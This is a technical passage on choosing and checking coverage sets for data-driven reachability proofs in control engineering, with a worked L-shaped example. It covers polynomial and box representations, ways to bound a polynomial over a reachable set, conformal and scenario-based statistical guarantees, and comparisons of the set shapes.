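The closest precedent for training coverage uses k = 1. *Data-conforming data-driven control* (2024) designs a controller whose state-action pairs stay close to the recorded ones. One term of its penalty is tr(Γ⁻¹Γ′), where Γ is the joint covariance of the recorded pairs and Γ′ is that of the new controller's pairs. If the recorded and new pairs have the same mean, this term is the average of C − 1 over the new pairs. Penalizing it keeps the new pairs near the data on average, but a reachability proof needs C ≤ γ at every pair.

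### Minimum-volume polynomials

The Christoffel function reflects the density of the samples, and nothing in its construction minimises the volume of the set. Dabbene and Henrion (2018), in *Minimum volume semialgebraic sets for robust estimation*, look for a small set directly. They choose a box B around the data and solve

minimise ∫ p(z) dz over B, subject to p ≥ 0 on B and p(zᵢ) ≥ 1 at every sample,

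where p is a polynomial of a chosen degree. The set is { z in B : p(z) ≥ 1 }, which is a sublevel set of −p.

The integral replaces the volume, which has no usable formula. Since p is at least 1 on the set and at least 0 elsewhere in B, the integral can't be smaller than the set's volume. As the degree grows, the smallest integral approaches the smallest volume, but at any fixed degree a smaller set may exist.

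The conditions at the samples are linear in the coefficients of p. To ensure that p ≥ 0 on the whole box, Dabbene and Henrion use sums of squares. If the box is the set where certain polynomials g₁, g₂, … are all nonnegative, it is enough to write

p = r₀ + r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + …,

where each rᵢ is a sum of squares of polynomials and so can't be negative. Finding such rᵢ is a semidefinite program. A quicker option imposes p ≥ 0 only on a dense grid of points, which leaves a linear program. The resulting set still contains every sample, but p may dip below zero between grid points, so the integral no longer limits the volume.

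For the samples −3, −2, 2 and 3 and the box [−6, 6], the best polynomial of degree 4 is

p(z) = 1 − (z² − 4)(z² − 9)/864.

The polynomial p is at least 1 exactly on [−3, −2] and [2, 3]. The Christoffel function for k = 2, which also has degree 4, gave slightly larger intervals. However, p(0) is 0.958, so setting the level for p 5% too low would include the whole gap between the intervals. The Christoffel function is 7.76 at 0, more than twice its level.

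The result also depends on the box. With degree 2, the box [−6, 6] gives the set [−3, 3], but the box [−4, 4] gives p = 1 everywhere, so the set is the whole box. In one example, Dabbene and Henrion noticed unwanted pieces near the border of B, and they recommend a larger box.

In a one-dimensional example with samples at −½, 0 and ¼, the set was a single interval for degree 2, two intervals for degree 7 and three for degree 17. Its total length tends to zero as the degree increases, because three points have no length. The set must include every sample, even a lone outlier, whereas the Christoffel function gives more weight to dense regions.

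### Bounding the polynomial over a reachable set

The joint reachable set J lies in the coverage set if and only if the largest value of C on J is at most γ. If J is a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, substituting z = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ turns C into a polynomial in the weights αᵢ, each between −1 and 1, and preserves any generators that states and actions share. Finding the exact maximum of this polynomial is hard in general, so the analyst again computes an upper bound and compares it with γ. If the bound exceeds γ, evaluating C at the centre and corners of J may still show that J is not covered.

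Interval arithmetic takes the least work. It replaces each variable with its range and evaluates the formula on ranges. The result depends on how the formula is written. Take the two-cluster example with k = 2, where γ = 3.38, and let J = [2.2, 2.8]. Multiplied out, the function is

C(z) = 0.16z⁴ − 1.926z² + 7.76.

On J, z⁴ is at most 61.47 and z² is at least 4.84, so the bound is 9.83 − 9.32 + 7.76 = 8.27. This bound is useless because it combines z = 2.8 in the first term with z = 2.2 in the second. The original form, 1 + z²/6.5 + (z² − 6.5)²/6.25, gives 1 + 1.21 + 0.44 = 2.65, which proves that J is covered. This form is a sum of squares, and a Cholesky factor of M⁻¹ gives a sum-of-squares form for any C. Cutting J into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of generators.

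Bernstein coefficients give a tighter bound. To use them on J, write z = 2.2 + 0.6t, with t between 0 and 1, and express C as

b₀(1−t)⁴ + 4b₁t(1−t)³ + 6b₂t²(1−t)² + 4b₃t³(1−t) + b₄t⁴.

The five functions multiplying the coefficients b₀, …, b₄ are never negative on this interval and always add up to 1. C is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and can't exceed the largest. The coefficients are 2.19, 1.94, 1.85, 2.00 and 2.49, so C is at most 2.49 on J.

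This bound is exact because the largest coefficient is the last one, which equals C(2.8). *Bernstein Polynomial Relaxations for Polynomial Optimization Problems* (2015) calls this the vertex condition. If the largest coefficient is neither the first nor the last, the bound is usually too high. *Tight Bounds on Polynomials and Its Application to Dynamic Optimization Problems* (2024) shows that this can happen even for increasing polynomials. Halving the interval typically reduces the excess to about a quarter.

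The bound holds only on a unit box, so *Sapo* (2016), a reachability tool built on Bernstein coefficients, first adapts each polynomial to that box. For a zonotope, rescaling every weight to run from 0 to 1 achieves this. With p generators, there are up to (2k+1)ᵖ coefficients. For k = 2, that is up to 125 with three generators, 390,625 with eight and about 31 billion with 15. *PolyARBerNN* (2022) describes a much faster way to find the smallest and largest coefficients on a box where no variable changes sign.

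A sum-of-squares certificate avoids this list. The analyst looks for the smallest number γ′ for which

γ′ − C = r₀ + r₁(1 − α₁²) + … + rₚ(1 − αₚ²),

where C is written in terms of the weights and every rᵢ is a sum of squares. On the zonotope each 1 − αᵢ² is nonnegative, so C is at most γ′. In one dimension the bound is exact, which again gives 2.49 for the example. With several generators it may be too high, and allowing rᵢ of higher degree tightens it at greater cost. For k = 1 and constant r₁, …, rₚ, this is the semidefinite test for ellipsoids.

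The largest matrix in the semidefinite program has one row for each monomial of degree up to k in the p weights. With 15 generators, k = 2 gives a manageable 136 rows, but k = 4 gives 3,876, which is too many for general-purpose solvers. Solvers also satisfy the equation only approximately, so the analyst should add the possible error to γ′ before comparing it with γ. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2025) compares Bernstein and sum-of-squares methods for the related task of bounding polynomials that certify the safety of random systems.

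For a coverage check with k = 2, interval arithmetic on the sum of squares is a sensible first step. If that fails, Bernstein coefficients are practical for up to about eight generators, and a sum-of-squares certificate is practical for more.

### Scores that are not polynomials

Any function that is low near the data can define a sublevel set. Devonport and colleagues point out that replacing the products of monomials in C with a kernel, such as exp(−‖z − z′‖²), gives the variance of a Gaussian process model. One-class classifiers and neural scores also define sublevel sets. Huang and colleagues use the error that a diffusion model makes when it removes noise from a state. On their oscillator, the overlap between the estimated and true sets was 89% of the area of their union, compared with 38% for the Christoffel function.

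A containment check still needs the maximum of such a score over J, but Bernstein coefficients and sums of squares do not apply directly. The kernel function involves every pair of samples, so interval arithmetic on it adds up many overestimates. Evaluating the diffusion score at one point takes 24 passes through a neural network with random noise, and bounding the score over J would require bounding all 24 passes over all of J.

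## Setting the size of the set and testing it on data

Every representation has one adjustable number that controls the size of the set. To choose it from data, the engineer scores each state-action pair by the smallest value of that number at which the set contains the pair.

| Coverage set | Size setting | Score of a pair z |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull plus a ball | Radius of the ball | Distance from z to the hull |
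| Hull, with samples dropped in a fixed order | Number of samples kept | Smallest number kept whose hull contains z |
| Zonotope or ellipsoid | Scale factor about the centre | Factor at which the boundary reaches z |
| Balls around the samples | Radius | Distance from z to the nearest sample |
| Polynomial sublevel set | Level γ | C(z) |

### Splitting the data by runs

A run is one recorded trajectory from start to finish. The engineer assigns whole runs at random to three groups and then works through them in order:

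1. Build the shape from the first group. This includes choosing directions, scaling the axes and discarding outliers.
2. Give each run in the second group the largest score among its pairs, and set the size from these scores.
3. Count the runs in the third group that leave the set at any step, and report the count with an upper limit on the share of future runs that would leave it.

The engineer calculates the error bound ε last, because it depends on the finished set. If the engineer changes the set after seeing the count, the third group no longer gives an independent test. The reported limit still holds, however, if the balls have a fixed radius and the only change is to add the second and third groups as new centres, because this only enlarges the set. The engineer must then recalculate ε.

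Splitting individual time steps, rather than whole runs, between the building and test groups makes the set appear to contain much more new data than it does. Suppose successive pairs in a run are 0.01 apart and different runs stay at least 0.3 apart. The engineer assigns each time step to either group with equal probability and draws balls of radius 0.03 around the building samples. A test pair falls outside the set only if its six nearest neighbours in the run, three before and three after, are also in the test group. This has probability 1/64, so the set appears to contain about 98% of new data. But a new run that stays at least 0.3 from the others would have no pairs in the set.

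Scoring whole runs also suits a proof, which requires the system to stay in the set at every step. If a set contained 95% of single pairs and misses were independent, only 8% of 50-step runs would lie entirely inside it. In their work on conformalized reachability, Huang and colleagues also give each run one score, its largest prediction error. The number of calibration runs needed then doesn't depend on run length, and 100 were enough for both 5 and 50 steps.

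### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the second group has n = 100 runs, and the set should miss at most a share α = 0.05 of future runs. Split conformal prediction sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. Here that is the 96th score, which is the fifth largest. A new run's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions relative to these scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 5/101, just under 5%.

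That probability is an average over all the calibration groups the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one, and the set built from it may miss more than 5% of runs. This happens if at most four of the 100 calibration runs exceed the score that exactly 5% of all runs exceed, because the fifth largest calibration score then lies below it. The probability of this is 43.6% under the binomial distribution. When Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times, it happened in 44.2% of cases.

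A training-conditional guarantee holds for the threshold actually computed, except with a chosen probability δ. The engineer finds the largest k for which

P(at most k of n runs exceed the true 95% score) ≤ δ,

and uses the (k+1)-th largest score. For n = 100 this probability is 0.6% for k = 0, 3.7% for k = 1 and 11.8% for k = 2. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is therefore the second largest score. Even k = 0 requires (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and for α = δ = 0.05 the smallest such n is 59. With fewer runs, no threshold gives this guarantee.

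The stronger guarantee needs a larger set, but the difference shrinks as runs are added. The last column gives the increase in volume that Huang and colleagues measured for their five-dimensional reachable sets:

| Calibration runs | Average guarantee | Training-conditional guarantee | Extra volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | third largest score | largest | 39% |
| 100 | fifth largest | second largest | 27% |
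| 1,000 | 50th largest | 39th largest | 6% |

### Holdout tests and scenario optimisation

The third group provides a holdout test. If k of M test runs leave the set, the upper limit on the share of runs that the set misses is the largest e for which a binomial variable with M trials and success probability e has at least a δ chance of being k or less. With 100 test runs and δ = 0.05, the limit is 3.0% if none leave the set and 6.2% if two do. The test works however the engineer built the set.

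Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, tried different ways to divide 3,000 independent samples of a Duffing oscillator's final state. They set δ to one in a billion:

| Samples for building | Samples for testing | Upper limit on missed share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% |
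| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% |

The set built from ten samples was poor. The set tested on ten samples was probably good, but so small a test could provide little evidence of that.

Scenario optimisation needs no test group. It finds the smallest set that contains all the samples, then counts the support samples, those whose removal would change the set. Efron's identity for hulls uses the same idea, but the scenario result holds for the particular set found, with a stated confidence. On the 3,000 oscillator samples it gave a limit of 3.5%, about twice the best holdout limit. It took 22 minutes, because the program had to solve the problem again with each sample removed in turn, while the holdout runs took 10 to 15 seconds.

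For a grid, finding the support samples takes no extra work, since one sample per occupied cell is enough to determine the set. Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, divided the oscillator's state space into m = 400 cells. With N samples and s occupied cells, the missed share is at most

1 − ( δ / (m·C(N, s)) )^(1/(N−s)),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s of N samples. They had 1,000 samples in 67 cells, which gives 25.1%. If the engineer had built the grid from half of these samples and none of the other 500 had fallen outside, the holdout limit would have been 4.1%. In high dimensions nearly every sample occupies its own cell, so s is close to N and the scenario bound says almost nothing.

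Scenario optimisation can also drop samples to get a smaller set. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare this with calibration. For a convex problem with p free parameters and k dropped samples, the condition is

C(k+p−1, k) · P(at most k+p−1 of N samples fall outside) ≤ δ,

where the probability assumes that each sample falls outside with probability α. If only the size is free, p = 1 and the condition is exactly the training-conditional rule. Fitting the whole shape at once takes many more samples. An ellipsoid in 15 dimensions has 135 parameters, so for α = δ = 0.05 it needs about 3,100 samples even if k = 0, compared with 59 for calibrating the size of an ellipsoid whose shape is already fixed.

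The calibration guarantee requires the engineer to choose α before looking at the scores. The 2026 paper found that earlier work broke this rule by counting the runs outside a set first and then quoting the guarantee for the α that matched the count. One remedy is to divide δ by n + 1, the number of possible counts. In the paper's tests, this correction raised the limit from 2.26% to 2.80% with 1,500 samples and from 0.73% to 0.84% with 15,000. The holdout limit needs no such correction if the set stays fixed.

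### Empty space that held-out runs never visit

Suppose the old controller kept the system oscillating, so the recorded pairs fill a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1. The engineer uses the whole disc of radius 1 as the coverage set. None of 1,000 test runs leaves the disc, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of future runs will leave it. But 81% of the disc's area contains no data, and its centre is 0.9 from the nearest sample. The engineer would not discover this from more test runs, because they all stay in the ring.

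The covering radius can show that a set is too large, but not that it is too small. A set of tiny balls around the samples used to build it has a tiny covering radius and excludes nearly all new data. The engineer therefore has to report both the covering radius and the fraction of new data that the set contains.

To bound the covering radius of a set D that is not a union of balls, the engineer can cover D with small boxes and find the sample nearest to each box's centre c. If that sample is at distance s from c and the box's corners are at distance h from c, every point of the box is within s + h of a sample. The largest s + h over all boxes is an upper bound on the covering radius, and the largest s among centres that lie in D is a lower bound. In the ring example, squares of side 0.1 with one centred at the origin give an upper bound of 0.97 and a lower bound of 0.9. Only boxes where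 s + h is too high need to be divided further.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Testing random points instead avoids this growth but can miss a large hole in the data. If 59 points drawn uniformly from D all lie within b of a sample, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of D's volume is farther than b from the data, but that 5% can be a single hole. In a ball of radius 1, a hole with a share α of the volume can have radius α^(1/d), which for α = 0.05 is 0.22 in two dimensions, 0.61 in six and 0.82 in 15.

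The 2025 paper by Dietrich and colleagues uses this construction to show that guaranteeing a function with Lipschitz constant L never exceeds γ in the d-dimensional unit ball takes at least about (L/γ)ᵈ samples. The distance to the nearest sample has L = 1, so for γ = 0.5 this means 64 points in six dimensions and 32,768 in 15. It takes less computation to bound the distance only over the joint reachable sets that the proof uses, by splitting them as for a union of balls.

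### The covering radius as an error term

Some reachability methods include the covering radius in the computed sets. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020) do this for nonlinear systems in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*. They fit a linear model at each step and widen its prediction by the noise bound, the range of the model's errors on the samples, and a term that uses the covering radius to account for gaps between samples. For linear systems, they enclose all models that fit the data in a matrix zonotope, whose centre and generators are matrices, and need no covering radius.

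In this method, the gap term is L·δ in every coordinate, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics f and δ is the covering radius over every reachable state combined with every allowed input. The reachable states aren't known before the computation, so the engineer must assume a region that contains them and check afterwards that it did. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, the later journal version, notes that using a separate L and δ for each step can tighten the sets. It also halves the gap term to L·δ/2, although its proof still bounds the change in f by L·δ.

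Even the full term can be too small. Suppose f(z) = z for z ≤ 1 and f(z) = 2 − z for z > 1, and the samples fill [0, 1]. The fitted model g(z) = z has no error on the samples. At z = 1.2, L is 1 and δ is 0.2, so the method predicts an interval from 1.0 to 1.4, but the true value is 0.8. (Smoothing the corner of f hardly changes these numbers.) The proof accounts for how much f changes between z and the nearest sample, but not for how much the model's prediction changes over the same distance. The term should therefore use a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, as Knuth and colleagues do. That constant is 2 here, which widens the interval to run from 0.8 to 1.6, and this contains the true value.

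Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025), in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, update the set of models with each new measurement so that it can follow a slowly changing system. They estimate δ as the largest distance between any sample and its nearest neighbour. The samples can come from earlier recordings or from a sliding window of recent data. This paper and the journal version recommend the estimate only for evenly spread data.

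The estimate can be far too low when the data are uneven. If the samples are 0, 0.1, …, 1 and 3, 3.1, …, 4, the estimate is 0.1, but the point 2 is at distance 1 from the data. A sliding window is especially risky, because if successive pairs are 0.01 apart, the estimate is about 0.01 however little of the region the window covers. In high dimensions the estimate is too low even for a perfect grid. With spacing h the estimate is h, but the centre of a grid cell is h√d/2 from the nearest sample, which is more than h in five or more dimensions.

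### Verifying a new controller

All the calibration, holdout and scenario guarantees apply to runs from the same source as the data. If a new controller makes no run more than w times as likely as before, the share of runs that the set misses grows by at most a factor of w. But w can grow quickly with the number of steps. For example, a factor of 1.2 per step becomes about 38 after 20 steps. No finite w exists for the controllers in the band example, where the data contain no pair with state 0.8 and action 0.4.

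Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a five-dimensional linear system. They recorded 100 training runs and 100 calibration runs, each five steps long, with random starting states and inputs, and aimed for 95% coverage. They then changed the source of the test runs. The first method in the table scales a box around the recorded states, much as one would calibrate a coverage set. The second calibrates the distance from each state to the model's predicted set. The third calibrates the model's prediction error and adds it to the predicted set.

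| Test runs | Box around states | Distance to predicted set | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the data | 97.7% | 98.2% | 100.00% |
| Start at corners of the initial set | 73.8% | 62.1% | 99.98% |
| Feedback controller | 83.0% | 97.0% | 100.00% |
| Start at a corner, constant extreme input | 11.3% | 66.7% | 100.00% |

The first two methods gave sets with about a sixth of the third's volume, but they lost coverage because their scores depend on where the old runs went. The third method's score consists of noise, which the controller doesn't affect, and the model's error. If the model's error contributes at most ρ to the score for every allowed state and input, raising the threshold by 2ρ makes the guarantee valid for any controller. The linear model in this experiment was accurate enough not to need this correction, but a neural network has no such ρ outside its training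 data.

A method that encloses all models consistent with the data does not depend on a distribution, but it needs a bound on the noise and can give much larger sets. In the same paper, matrix-zonotope sets had 2.6 times the volume of the third method's sets when the noise moved all five states together, and 47 million times the volume when the noise in each state was independent.

An error bound ε calibrated on old runs can fail even if a new controller stays in the coverage set D. Suppose the model's error exceeds ε in only 1% of the old runs, always in one corner of D. If a new controller keeps the system in that corner, the error can exceed ε in every run even though every containment check passes. ε therefore has to depend on the covering radius rather than on the fraction of old runs in which the error stayed within ε.

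A weaker guarantee holds when the source of the runs changes slightly. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, build sets that contain each recorded run even if it shifts by up to a distance R. They measure the change in the source by the Wasserstein distance μ, the smallest average distance the old runs must move to match the new distribution. If the runs move by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of them can move farther than R, so the share of runs outside the set grows by at most μ/R.

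In their test, Pantazis and Chong widened the spread of the starting states and disturbances by about 5% and shifted the means slightly. They bound the resulting shift in distribution by μ = 0.0243, which adds 24 percentage points to the limit for R = 0.1 but 2.4 for R = 1. The measured share stayed below the limit for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes. They warn that the extra term can become large when the distributions differ significantly. In the band example, the new controller moves the pair at state 0.8 by 1.2, three times the band's full width in that direction. A margin large enough to allow for this would fill in the empty space that the coverage set is meant to exclude.

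### Outliers and sensor noise

The effect of dropping a sample depends on which group it comes from. The engineer may drop samples from the building group by any rule, because calibration and testing come afterwards. Ignoring the largest scores in the calibration group, however, weakens the claim. With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the limit on the missed share is 3.0% if the threshold is the largest score, 4.7% if the engineer ignores one run, and 10.2% if they ignore five. These figures assume that the engineer fixes the number of ignored runs in advance.

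If the engineer removes runs because of a known sensor fault, the claim covers only runs without that fault. The rule for recognising the fault must not depend on the score and must apply equally to the test group. Otherwise the engineer could discard any run that the set failed to contain.

Pantazis and Chong give each run a slack variable, the amount by which it may extend beyond the set, rather than making a yes-or-no decision about it. Their program minimises the size of the set plus ρ times the total slack, where ρ is here a penalty the engineer chooses. A larger ρ gives a larger set that leaves out fewer runs. They then count the runs that lie outside the set or touch its boundary, and the limit on the missed share increases with this count.

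With a union of balls, a single faulty sample adds a ball where there are no real data. Calibration and holdout tests can't detect the extra ball, since adding a ball never puts a run outside the set. One precaution is to count a pair as covered only if samples from at least two different runs lie within r of it.

Sensor noise also affects the error bound. Suppose each recorded state is within η of the true one. A point within b of a recorded pair is then within b + η of the true pair. The recorded next state is off by up to η, and the model's prediction by up to K·η, where K is the Lipschitz constant of g. The bound ε = L·b + e becomes

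ε = L(b + η) + e + η + K·η.

With L = 0.2, b = 0.1, e = 0.02 and K = 1, noise of η = 0.01 raises ε from 0.04 to 0.062.

If the noise is unbounded, Huang and colleagues choose η so that the noise exceeds it with probability at most q at any one step. They enlarge the initial set and every reachable set by η, and the guaranteed coverage for runs of N steps falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − (N+1)q. In their test with N = 5, they kept the total at 95% by setting α = 0.04 and q = 0.01/6. For noise with the same variance, η was 0.0020 for uniform noise, 0.0041 for Gaussian noise and 0.0078 for Student-t noise, which has heavier tails.

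*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* instead estimates the combined effect of sensor noise and model error from the range of errors in the data. It gives a formal guarantee only if the samples include the most extreme combinations of the two. An engineer who doesn't know the true system cannot check whether they do.

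## One dataset, several representations: a worked comparison

Suppose an engineer records a system with one state x and one action u in two campaigns. In the first, x ranges from 0 to 3 while u stays between 0 and 1. In the second, u ranges from 0 to 3 while x stays between 0 and 1. The samples densely fill an L-shape,

[0,3] × [0,1] together with [0,1] × [0,3],

with area 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The data contain no pair in which both x and u exceed 1, so the L has an empty notch.

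### The area each set claims

The union of two boxes represents the L exactly and has area 5. If the samples lie on a grid with spacing 0.1, there are 561 of them. Boxes of half-width 0.1 around the samples extend the L by 0.1 on every side, so their union has area 2 × 3.2 × 1.2 − 1.2² = 6.24.

The convex hull has corners (0,0), (3,0), (3,1), (1,3) and (0,3). It is the square [0,3] × [0,3] without the triangle with vertices (3,1), (1,3) and (3,3), so its area is 9 − 2 = 7. The axis-aligned bounding box is the whole square, with area 9.

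Swapping x and u leaves the L unchanged, so its principal directions are (1,1) and (1,−1). Over the data, x + u runs from 0 to 4 and x − u from −3 to 3. The box aligned with these directions has sides 4/√2 and 6/√2, so its area is 12.

Any ellipse around the L contains the triangle (0,0), (3,0), (0,3), which has area 4.5. The smallest ellipse around a triangle has 4π/(3√3) ≈ 2.42 times the triangle's area, here 10.9. That ellipse leaves out (3,1) and (1,3), so the L needs a larger one. The smallest is

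(x + u − 2.25)² + ½(x − u)² ≤ 2.25²,

with area 11.2.

The polynomial set is a sublevel set of the inverse Christoffel function with k = 2. The function's maximum on the L is 29.1, at (3,1) and (1,3), so we use 29.1 as the level. By numerical integration, the set has an area of about 9.9, which is larger than the area of the upright box.

The table adds the covering radius and the resulting error bound ε, assuming that the model's error is at most 0.02 on the samples and changes at a rate of at most 0.2. It treats the samples as filling the L completely.

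| Coverage set | Area | Covering radius | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 5.0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 561 small boxes | 6.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Convex hull | 7.0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Upright box | 9.0 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| Polynomial, k = 2 | 9.9 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Smallest ellipse | 11.2 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Box along principal directions | 12.0 | 1.50 | 0.32 |

The upright box has a smaller area than the three sets below it but the largest ε, because its corner (3,3) is so far from the data.

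### Three reachable sets

Let A = [0.2, 0.8] × [1.5, 2.5]. It lies inside the L, so every set that contains the L also contains A.

Let B = [1.2, 1.6] × [1.2, 1.6]. It lies in the notch, and its points are between 0.2 and 0.6 from the nearest data. The two boxes and the 561 small boxes do not contain B, but all the other sets do. For example, x + u can reach 4 in the hull but is at most 3.2 on B. The polynomial is at most 9.8 on B, below its level of 29.1. A level low enough to exclude even one corner of B would also exclude all five outer corners of the L, where the polynomial is at least 20.7.

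Accepting B does not make a proof wrong if ε is valid on the whole coverage set. But the analyst must then use that larger ε everywhere, even for sets like A that stay among the samples. If the closed loop halves every deviation at each step, repeated widening by ε adds up to 2ε on each side, which is 0.44 for the hull and 0.04 for the two boxes.

Let C = [0.5, 0.9] × [0.8, 1.2]. The L covers C, but whether a simple test can confirm this depends on how the engineer stored the L. If it is stored as the boxes [0,3] × [0,1] and [0,1] × [1,3], C crosses their border at u = 1 and fits in neither. Splitting C there gives two pieces that each fit in one box. If the L is stored as the overlapping boxes [0,3] × [0,1] and [0,1] × [0,3], C fits in the second without a split.

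Because the two boxes overlap, any axis-aligned box inside this L fits within one of them, but a slanted set may not. Under the controller u = 1.7 − x, the states from 0.2 to 1.5 give a segment from (0.2, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.2). The segment lies entirely in the L but not entirely in either box, so the analyst still has to split it.

### Storing the gap instead

The engineer can also store the L as the square [0,3] × [0,3] minus the notch. A reachable set is then covered if it lies in the square and contains no point with both x and u above 1. For a zonotope, one small linear program checks the second condition by finding the largest value of min(x − 1, u − 1) over the set, which must not be positive. This value is 0.6 for B, −0.1 for C and −0.15 for the slanted segment, so B fails and the other two pass without being split.

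This test is exact, and it can scale much better than a list of boxes. Suppose a robot has five joints, each with its own state and action, and the data for each joint fill such an L independently. In the combined ten-dimensional space, the data fill the union of 2⁵ = 32 overlapping boxes. The hull has (7/5)⁵ ≈ 5.4 times the volume of this union, and the upright box has 18.9 times. Subtracting the gaps takes only five notches, one per joint. The method works when the empty space consists of a few large convex pieces, but it doesn't help when the data follow a thin curve, because nearly everything is a gap.

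### Published comparisons

No published study seems to have compared coverage sets of different shapes inside a reachability proof, so the L-shape figures are an original calculation. The closest is the 2026 comparison by Dietrich and colleagues, but it compares methods for giving a set a statistical guarantee rather than different set shapes.

Such comparisons do exist for optimisation over learned models. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) tested six validity domains on seven benchmark functions with 2 to 10 inputs. For each function, they drew ten datasets of 1,000 normally distributed samples and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each dataset. They then searched each domain for the input with the lowest prediction and measured the model's error there. The last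 column gives the neural network's average error on Powell's function, which has four inputs. Without a validity domain, the average error was 11,487.

| Validity domain | Closest coverage set | Average reduction in error | Error on Powell's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Union of boxes | 82% | 284 |
| One-class support vector machine | Sublevel set of a kernel function | 75% | 739 |
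| Nearest neighbour | Union of cells | 63% | 1,117 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Covariance ellipsoid | 52% | 2,036 |
| Convex hull | Convex hull | 50% | 1,738 |
| Principal components | Thin layer around a flat subspace | 23% | 5,145 |

The trees in an isolation forest cut the space at random values of single coordinates until they have separated the samples. Outliers end up alone after a few cuts. Shi and colleagues accept a point only if, in every tree, it takes more than five or six cuts to reach the final region containing that point. Each final region is a box, so the accepted set is a union of boxes.

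Two of the rankings need careful interpretation. The nearest-neighbour domain used only the 10% of samples with the best recorded outcomes, and this selection may itself have steered the search towards good solutions. The principal-components domain allowed almost no movement in one direction and left the others free, so its poor result does not apply to a box fitted along the principal directions.

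In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues removed all samples near the true optimum, leaving a hole. The isolation forest again gave the best solution most often, in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model. On Powell's function with the neural network, its error was 291, compared with 1,320 for the hull.

Later experiments by Zhu and Burer weaken the case for isolation forests. The ordinary hull had a lower median error than the isolation forest on four of seven functions with uniform samples, and on five of seven with normal ones. Part of the difference may be because Zhu and Burer compare medians, while Shi and colleagues compare averages, in which a few very large errors count for more. The abstract of the journal version, *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Optimization over Pre-Trained Predictive Models*, is also more cautious than the preprint, saying only that the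 new approaches "compare favorably" with earlier ones.

Running times also varied. On Powell's function, most searches by Shi and colleagues took under two seconds, but those with the support vector machine and linear regression used nearly the full hour allowed. In one of Zhu and Burer's tests, the isolation forest took hours, while the other domains took seconds.

Chemists face a similar choice for models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* found that convex hulls and probability densities excluded the most test compounds, which limited how often the models could be used.

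Because all these studies look only at individual points, their rankings are no more than a rough guide for reachability proofs.

### All the representations side by side

In the table, N is the number of samples, d the joint dimension, p the number of generators of the reachable set and s the number of monomials in the polynomial. "Pass or unknown" means that a failed test leaves coverage undecided.

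| Coverage set | Numbers stored | Building it | Checking a zonotope | Holes | Intersection of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright box | 2d | One pass over the data | Exact, arithmetic only | Filled | A box, or empty |
| Hull as facets | d + 1 per facet; facets can grow like N^⌊d/2⌋ | Practical up to about d = 6 | Exact, arithmetic only | Filled | A polytope; join the two lists |
| Hull as samples | Up to Nd | Nothing to compute | One linear program with N(p + 1) weights, pass or unknown; exact by testing every corner | Filled | A polytope with new corners to compute |
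| Box along principal directions | d(d + 1) | Covariance matrix and its eigenvectors | Exact, arithmetic only | Filled | A polytope with at most 4d facets |
| Zonotope with m generators | d(m + 1) | Linear program that grows with Nm | Linear program that grows with mp, pass or unknown | Filled | A constrained zonotope |
| Ellipsoid | d(d + 3)/2 | About Nd² operations per iteration | Semidefinite program, pass or unknown | Filled | Generally not an ellipsoid |
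| Union of K boxes | 2dK; K can grow exponentially with d | Clustering, or none with one box per sample | Splitting or mixed-integer program; exact but slow in the worst case | Left out | A union of up to K² boxes |
| Polynomial sublevel set | s(s + 1)/2 | About Ns² + s³ operations | Upper bound on the polynomial, pass or unknown | Left out if the degree is high enough | Two inequalities to check |

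*Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) describes zonotope bundles, which store an intersection as a list of zonotopes. This list is enough to check containment. Fewer exact tests are available when J is curved. For constrained polynomial zonotopes, *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for containment, so a set that fails them may still be contained.

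If J is itself an upright box, the problem for unions of boxes is known as Klee's coverage, and there is a faster exact method than testing every combination of intervals. According to *On the quantum time complexity of divide and conquer* (2023), an algorithm by Chan solves it in time proportional to K^(d/2) for any fixed d of at least 3. With 1,000 boxes in four dimensions, that means roughly a million operations, compared with 16 trillion combinations. In 15 dimensions, doubling the number of boxes multiplies the time by about 180. *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* (2015) reports that Chan conjectured that no purely combinatorial algorithm can do better for the related problem of computing the union's volume.

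### Choosing a set

The engineer doesn't need the tightest set, only one whose ε is small enough for the proof to succeed. It makes sense to start with the simplest and stop as soon as one works:

1. Fit an upright box and a box along the principal directions, and require J to lie in both. This needs no solver and works in any dimension. For the L, the intersection of the two is exactly the convex hull.
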